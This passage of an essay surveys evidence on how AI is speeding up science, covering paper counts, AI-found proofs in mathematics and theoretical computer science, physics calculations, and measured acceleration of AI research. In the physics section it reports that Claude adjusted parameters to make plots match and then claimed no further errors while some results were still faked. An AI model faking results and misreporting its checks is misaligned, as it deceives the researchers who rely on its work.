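Publication counts, which are more objective than self-reports, have gone up. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that researchers who used AI language models produced between 23.7 and 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. The increase was largest in the social sciences and humanities and among authors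 whose first language is not English.

This pattern suggests that much of the gain comes from help with writing. If AI mainly sped up reasoning that a computer can check, mathematics and computer science should have gained more than the humanities. Faster writing is valuable, especially for people who used to struggle with English, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more findings. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex language had become a sign of a weaker paper, when it used to indicate a better one.

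Hao and colleagues (2026) found a bigger difference in a larger study, which covered 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. In it, researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of this gap may exist because productive, well-funded researchers are more likely to adopt new tools, so it is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on a typical scientist.

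The extra papers also need reviewers, and Castellacci and colleagues warn that the top journals and research funders may receive more submissions than they can handle.

### Can papers multiply while progress does not?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that what benefits individual scientists does not necessarily benefit science as a whole. Over the past century, the number of papers grew by orders of magnitude while measures of breakthroughs and disruption stayed flat, which they call the "production-progress gap". (A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it instead of the older work it built on.) If something other than a shortage of papers holds science back, a tool for producing papers faster will widen the gap. It could also slow progress, for example by making good work harder to find among weak work.

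Some recent evidence fits this worry. Hao and colleagues found that AI adoption shrank the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 per cent and reduced their engagement with each other's work by 22 per cent, as AI users moved towards areas with plenty of data. About half of the scientists in the Google survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition. Invented references are also becoming more common. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023.

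However, the historical trend is weak evidence about AI, because it reflects what happened when institutions added human researchers and rewarded them for publishing. The studies that Castellacci and colleagues cite to show that novelty and breakthroughs have stayed flat date from 2011 to 2023, too early to capture the effect of today's models. Economists also dispute whether the trend is flat, partly because disruption and novelty are hard to measure.

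AI may also ease some of the causes of the slowdown. A common explanation is that each generation has to learn more before it can contribute anything new, and that specialists in different fields no longer read each other's work. A system trained on the literature of many fields could help with both problems, and could let small teams do work that now takes large ones. In mathematics, AI has gone beyond producing papers and settled well-known open problems during 2026, so more output can mean more progress where results are easy to check.

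Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that a count of papers cannot show a speed-up, and the narrowing of topics is a reason to take their warning seriously. But they do not show that AI will fail to speed up discovery. The effect probably differs by field, depending on whether researchers can sort good results from bad as fast as AI produces them.

### Different measures, different orders

The available comparisons between fields do not measure the same thing, and they do not give the same ranking.

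| Measure | Fields near the top | Fields near the bottom | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Claude relative to number of researchers | Computer science, AI | Chemistry, medicine | Company usage logs |
| Share of scientists who expect AI to cut a ten-year discovery to under three years | Mathematics and statistics (31%), computing (28%) | Engineering (10%) | Opinions of ChatGPT users |
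| Share of saved time left after checking | Not reported | Health and life sciences | Self-reports |
| Growth in papers among AI users | Social sciences, humanities | Not reported | Preprint counts |

The first three rows fit the hypothesis that computing and mathematics speed up first and the laboratory sciences later, but none of them measures results. The expectations come from only 250 people, so the figure for each field may depend on a few dozen answers. *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI's value* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) also fits this hypothesis, reporting that 1 per cent of the life-science professionals surveyed said AI had value in the wet lab.

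Usage logs also tend to assign too many chats to generic activities common to many occupations, as *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found by comparing them with a representative survey of American workers. A request to fix a script looks much the same whether a biologist or a computer scientist sends it. Logs from a single product also miss the specialised models, which the scientists in the Google survey used about as much as coding assistants. Those models matter most in some of the fields that look slow in chat logs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds the clearest AI breakthroughs in areas with good existing data, including structural biology, physics, chemistry and materials science. Part of a laboratory field can therefore advance early because researchers spent decades building a suitable database, even while most of the field waits for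 experiments.

To establish the order in which AI actually speeds up fields, researchers would need to compare the rate of confirmed results in each field before and after AI. But most fields have no agreed list of open questions. Mathematics comes closest, because mathematicians keep lists of open problems and can agree on whether a proof has settled one.

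## Why did mathematics and theoretical computer science move first?

Lists of open problems show a much larger speed-up than surveys of scientists do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months before the analysis appeared in December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to study what computers can and can't do efficiently, has had a similar year.

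### What the count measures

Thirty-two problems in half a year is a rate of 64 a year, compared with less than one a year between 1992 and 2025. On this measure the speed-up is about 70-fold, or 16-fold compared with the best single year.

Neither figure describes mathematics as a whole. The list consists of famous problems that had piled up over decades, and at the current pace it would run out in about a year. Ranking problems by mentions measures attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance. The count also leaves out new definitions and theories, which can matter more than any single answer. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judged in its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated, but called the rate of solving problems from older lists a crude metric.

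Any such count also depends on what "resolved" means. A disproof settles a conjecture as fully as a proof does, but partial results are harder to classify. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63 per cent of these as fully solved and another 27 per cent as settled in special cases. A problem's status can also change without any new mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some of them because somebody had found or verified an old solution.

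Most AI results in these fields are general proofs, so the ability to search for counterexamples cannot explain the speed-up. A single counterexample can disprove a general claim, and computers are good at searching for one. Some of the first big results of 2026 were counterexamples, including one to the Jacobian conjecture in July. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372).

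### From a guess to a checked proof

A mathematician working on a conjecture tries an idea, finds where it fails and tries another. All of this is reasoning or calculation, so an AI system can do every step without waiting for an instrument, a cell culture or an ethics committee. The share of work left to people can therefore fall close to zero, and the gain depends mainly on how good and how cheap the AI is.

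Attempts can also run side by side. If a single attempt at a problem has a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one proof. The real figure would be lower, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A chemist who had to make eleven compounds for each one that worked would spend far more.

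Parallel attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the ones that worked. If a mathematician had to read a hundred long proofs to find the two correct ones, her reading time would be the bottleneck. Lean removes much of this work. A human or AI author writes the definitions and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, so they don't have to prove basic results again. As the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains, this lets mathematicians rely on work by strangers and by AI systems.

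The same check can help train a model by reinforcement learning, which needs a way to decide which attempts to reward. Human graders are slow, and a model can learn to write proofs that merely look convincing to them. A proof checker can grade millions of attempts, and it gives no reward for a wrong proof, however convincing. Some problems allow an even simpler check. Epoch AI chose the open problems in its *FrontierMath* collection so that a purpose-built program can test any proposed answer, even though nobody knows the answer yet.

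Reasoning alone can check a result in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Lean is the fastest and strictest way to do this, but it explains only part of why these fields moved first. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, its model first found the arguments, people then used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model translated them into Lean only afterwards, according to the company's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The models evidently do much of their searching in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI withdrew three of the 372 papers within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

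Checking proofs can still delay their release. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made three related results public hours earlier, but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

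Announcements of successes don't show how often AI fails. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it tried before announcing its ten solutions in August. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. They chose 68 of the 652 open problems on the Erdős list for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI models $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. OpenAI's success rate in October was about 9 per cent, but on different problems and with no Lean proof required. With success rates this low, a field benefits only if attempts and checks are cheap.

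AI companies' money and attention probably sped up progress in mathematics, but their interest alone doesn't explain why it moved first. Famous problems make good publicity, and Anthropic agreed to give $1 million in computing credits to a student competition on open problems after students at the California Institute of Technology asked on a whim. But companies would like to announce a cure for Alzheimer's disease even more, and no amount of computing would let them confirm one within a day.

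### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. Primes become rarer in a predictable way as numbers get larger. If the hypothesis is true, the predicted number of primes up to x differs from the true number by not much more than the square root of x.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a different new result about the zeta function. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who checked it, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November.

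Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, did much more than type in a question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge guided the approach, but has said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is therefore a joint result, and doesn't show that Claude could have found it alone.

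The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for people. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note and no paper. By the next day the Lean community had certified it as correct. They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers.

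1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. People had written it by 2025, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records, so nobody could have bent it to fit the proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same output file.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
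4. Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, as long as standard set theory is sound.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It covered all 175,187 files and showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and on no other unproved assumption. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed the same kinds of test.

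A human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, became public on 20 November, the same day as Alpöge's proof. It was 940 pages long and written for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, and Masullo himself considers it far from ready. AI can help check ordinary proofs too, though finding mistakes in a proof is easier than establishing that it has none.

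### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition on a list, where a condition looks like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment can take 2^n attempts. Better algorithms reduced this to about 1.3^n, which still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that there is some fixed number δ above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

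OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work the company released on 26 October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the proof came with a machine-checked Lean version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

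The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For example, the exponent could be √n, and with 10,000 variables 2^√n is 2^100, while 2^(n/10) is 2^1000. The exponent in an actual algorithm could be much closer to n. Such an algorithm can still be far too slow to use, and it doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Proving that they are equal would require an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

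Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. For some of these problems, the refutation directly provides a faster algorithm. One example is colouring a network of n points with three colours so that linked points always have different colours. With three variables per point, one for each colour, this becomes a 3-SAT problem with 3n variables, so the new algorithm also solves it in 2^o(n) steps, which the hypothesis had ruled out.

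For other problems, the known translation runs only in the opposite direction. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. The standard method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a substantially faster method would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stricter assumption about problems like 3-SAT with longer conditions. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the strong hypothesis is false too. The 2015 theorem remains true, but it is no longer a reason to think a faster method is impossible. The refutation doesn't provide a faster method either, so the question is open again. Cryptographers have a similar interest in which assumptions hold, because they need some problems to be hard.

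In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem means that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than classical computers need. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

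### Theoretical physics, where a proof checker is often missing

Much of theoretical physics, like mathematics, needs no laboratory equipment, but its results rarely come as formal proofs. So AI's progress in the field gives some idea of how far it can get when its work is checked less rigorously.

In 4 gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (August 2026), a former specialist in scattering amplitudes named in advance two problems that would count as meaningful tests of AI. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. They compute the amplitudes as a series of corrections, called loops, each much harder than the last. One of the two problems was to calculate the six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a highly symmetrical theory called N=4 super Yang-Mills. At a conference that June, the physicist Anastasia Volovich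 had already called this calculation a benchmark for any "AI takeover".

Anthropic's Claude Science completed the calculation in September. The blogger behind 4 gravitons put the cost at about $1,000 and doubted that AI could have done it six months earlier, but described the work as carrying out a known, difficult recipe, which is little evidence of whether AI can make the breakthroughs that define a field. The calculation also had better checks than most physics. Krys explains in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that these theories must obey principles such as conservation of momentum, and that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1. A wrong amplitude would probably violate some condition of this kind. Because N=4 super Yang-Mills is a simplified theory that doesn't describe the real world, nobody needed an accelerator to test the answer.

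Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had a rougher experience. In an essay Anthropic published in March 2026, he described guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory using only text prompts. They went through more than 110 drafts and finished in two weeks what he thought would usually take a year. But Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the mistake. When he asked it to check its work again, it reported no further errors, although some of the results were still faked. Schwartz found them because he knew the subject. Newer models are much better, but the episode shows what can go wrong when the only way to catch errors is for an expert to suspect them.

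Both calculations suited the model because they had a definite target and consisted of long symbolic work. The same is true of a physics result from early 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guessed a compact formula. Anthropic noted that physicists had chosen the problem and the conditions to study, while GPT-5.2 had simplified complicated expressions and spotted the pattern in them. According to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, two physicists, one of them a Nobel laureate, also brought their own question to Claude, and used it to get past a mathematical obstacle that had defeated them for ten years.

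Schwartz thinks the models lack "taste", Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI's Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* reports. A physicist with taste can tell which calculation is worth a year of work before doing it. No program can grade that judgement immediately, because the field may need a decade to find out whether a result mattered. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. The physics cases fit that prediction, but they also suggest that AI could become superb at calculations while remaining much less reliable at choosing them, since those choices can't be tested quickly.

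### Questions, understanding and use

Choosing questions matters in mathematics too. The AI systems that solved Erdős problems worked from a list that Thomas Bloom had spent years curating, and where Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were also existing questions. Mathematicians built up such lists over generations, and AI is now working through them quickly. Claude found the new result about the zeta function while trying to do something else, which suggests that models can also come across worthwhile questions, but one example doesn't show how often.

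Understanding is further behind. Mathematicians know the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly any could explain why. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof, written with the help of three companies' AI models, was 265 pages long by 22 November and still lacked full proofs of thirteen intermediate claims. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. By contrast, simpler proofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared after a few days, so the delay depends on the proof and not just on an AI having found it.

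Mathematicians can also learn about their own work from AI proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Somebody has to read the proofs to notice this, and mathematicians have little incentive to read them. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, argues that mathematicians say they value understanding above all but have built a system that may not reward it, and that they blame AI companies for a problem they created themselves. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from before the current wave of AI. He once announced a theorem on a slide without writing out the proof, and came to believe that his claim had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

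The students at Caltech changed their competition in response to this problem. Thousands of people had signed a letter against the competition, partly because they feared it would produce many poor papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, after talks with the critics, the organisers dropped the race to solve open problems and asked for new proofs of old results whose existing proofs are long and hard to follow. AI could help a great deal with such work, as the shortened Riemann proof suggests, but no program can check whether a person has understood an explanation.

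The last delay is between proving a theorem and applying it in technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process signals, but for a billion data points it would in theory save far less than a billionth of the work. The Riemann hypothesis is similar. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it was true now hold without that assumption, but anyone willing to take the risk could have used them already.

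Aaronson is confident that practical uses would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, and adds that people could also leave it to AI to understand and apply them. Leaving it to AI might lead to uses in software considerably sooner, because a programmer can try out a new algorithm the same day. When a theorem helps to design a battery or an aircraft, engineers still have to build and test the design before anyone can use it.

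## Is AI research speeding up itself?

AI research affects the order in which fields advance more than any other field does, because all the others use its results. When a company releases a better model, chemists, mathematicians and security engineers all get better AI labour. AI researchers get it too, often before the release, and use it to write code, set up tests and repair failed training runs, which helps them build the next model sooner. People call this loop, in which AI systems help build their successors, recursive self-improvement.

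The field's experiments also run on computers. To test a new training method, researchers train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. This work doesn't need a wet lab, but it does need chips, and a large training run can occupy thousands of them for months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased models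 but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

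The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa says it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

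A single large jump can also make a trend line steeper. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, scored far above the previous trend, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". From public models alone, one can argue that the pace was unchanged apart from this jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. However, dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. If human research produced the jump, 1.63 is a better guide than 1.9 to how much AI is speeding up research now.

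AI may not account for all of the remaining rise either. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress without AI labour. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, is not the cause. But one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Taken literally, 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 means that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9, AI alone would make it about 1.3 times as fast.

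Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The acceleration so far has come mainly from people working with AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be decisive. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The assessment is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

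### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

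In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

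Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the measurements can't confirm it or rule it out, because the estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 and the true figure could be above or below a doubling. The policy also compares the present with the fastest earlier period, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. But the policy also counts a speed-up that the company only expects, so Anthropic could meet the first condition before any index shows a doubling.

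### Evidence of slower change

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) says in one heading that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and in another that some components are being automated but humans remain involved.

A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement doesn't necessarily conflict with the October report. Google released more models in between, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug models, which can be valuable before it changes the overall pace. The October report is stronger evidence of the pace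 because it directly addresses end-to-end acceleration. But it describes the situation before the latest models, and Google may be some months behind Anthropic.

In an October test by the research group Epoch AI, AI agents working alone fell far short of human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked the agents to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and the models had never seen the paper describing it. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain. This early version of the test used only one method for comparison, so another might give a quite different figure.

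The result is consistent with METR's main finding. A model that can't find a good new method by itself can still save an experienced researcher several days of programming, if she decides what to try and discards the bad results. But the result is a reason to be cautious about benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is uncertain how far scores on well-specified tasks reflect broader real-world ability.

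### More researchers, same chips

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two times to double the pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on "compute multipliers", which are better methods that get more out of the same computing. Cotra estimates that if computing and methods each supplied half of past growth, and computing keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. If methods supplied two thirds of past growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

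Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Progress in methods then rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times faster progress needs four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that it needs ten times as much. She means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

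Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, estimating on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's code output rose by less, with each engineer producing about eight times as many lines per day as in 2021 to 2024, and the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the same code figure into several economic models and got an uplift of more than two in all of them, assuming that the code is as good as before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for Mythos, an earlier model. The match between ten and 12 is therefore weak support for Cotra's calculation.

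The calculation is also sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5, ten times as much labour would make methods improve only 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour would at most double the pace. The speed-up of 2.5 to three times that Cotra needs would then be impossible without more chips for experiments.

O'Shei makes a practical version of this objection in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026). A faster team can write code and fix failures in hours instead of days, but it still needs time on a computing cluster to test its ideas. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 test runs a week. If AI helps its researchers prepare 1,000 promising tests instead of 100, they can run the best 100, but the other 900 have to wait. A chemist with thousands of candidate compounds and a full instrument schedule has the same problem.

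Chips were evidently not the only limit on research at Anthropic. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. So there was some spare computing capacity for extra experiments, or at least small ones. The objection that chips limit research will matter more once that capacity is used up.

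The main reply is that better methods need less computing. If a new method reaches the same result with half the chips, a lab can run twice as many such tests with the chips it has. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback loops of this kind could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In a simple model, the number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If research needs only labour, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating.

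Now suppose that experiments matter as much as labour and each needs as many chips as ever. Doubling the AI researchers then multiplies research output by only the square root of two, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r = 1.5, this factor is 1.12, so progress slows down. But if doubling efficiency also halves the chips needed for each experiment, the lab can run twice as many, the factor returns to 0.79 and progress accelerates again. This value of r is invented, but for any value between 1 and 2, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether efficiency gains also reduce the chips each experiment needs.

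AI experiments will need less computing power only if small tests predict what will happen in large models. A method can work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers have to repeat some tests near full size. Companies also tend to use efficiency gains to improve their biggest models rather than to make them smaller. A full-size test may therefore need as many chips as before, however efficient the software becomes.

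Anthropic and its competitors probably have the data to settle much of this question. The most useful figures would show how fast methods improve for a given amount of experimental computing, and whether that rate keeps rising as AI labour grows. If it does, better ideas are making up for the shortage of chips. A flat rate and longer queues of untested ideas would support the objection that the shortage limits progress. It would also help to know how many improvements found in small tests still work at full scale, and whether labs with similar AI but fewer chips fall behind. O'Shei would watch for new architectures once researchers have exhausted the early optimisations.

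According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that the analysis behind this finding was redacted. Even full publication might not end the dispute. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that people who disagree also make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same data differently. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year, assumes that neither a limited supply of chips nor harder problems will stop it. The public evidence is too thin to support or rule out that assumption.

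### A timeline for the other fields

Faster AI research would let AI do the desk work of each later field sooner, but it would not shorten the physical work and waiting that follow. The total wait for a field is then a/k + b years, where a is the AI progress the field still needs, in years at the old pace, k is how many times faster AI research now moves, and b is the years of physical work and waiting. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

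| Field | AI progress needed (a) | Physical time (b) | Arrival at the old pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | 1 year | None | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |
| History | 6 years | None | 6 years | 3 years | 0.6 years |
| Chemistry | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Medicine | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 10 years | 8.4 years |

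If AI improves ten times as fast, the gap between software security and history shrinks from five years to half a year, because all of that gap is time spent waiting for better AI. History also moves ahead of chemistry, because historians don't need a laboratory. Medicine still comes more than eight years after software security, compared with 11 years at the old pace, and no value of k could bring that gap below eight years.

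Faster AI research would cut the time to prepare for dangers from software much more than it would cut the wait for protections that need laboratories or trials. At ten times the pace, software results that now take a year would arrive in about five weeks, while medicine would still take more than eight years.

The physical time in the table is fixed, although better AI could reduce it by designing more informative experiments or running robots. The table's figures also depend on AI research keeping up its new pace. A shortage of usable chips could prevent that, because labs can't use more chips until manufacturers build factories and power companies supply the electricity.

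## How far can automation relieve the laboratory sciences?

Robots could remove only some of the delays in physical laboratory work. A finished sample may sit in a fridge because everyone has gone home, and robots could end that wait. They can't make cells divide sooner, but scientists can sometimes avoid waiting for the cells by predicting the result or using a faster experiment.

### Where the time goes

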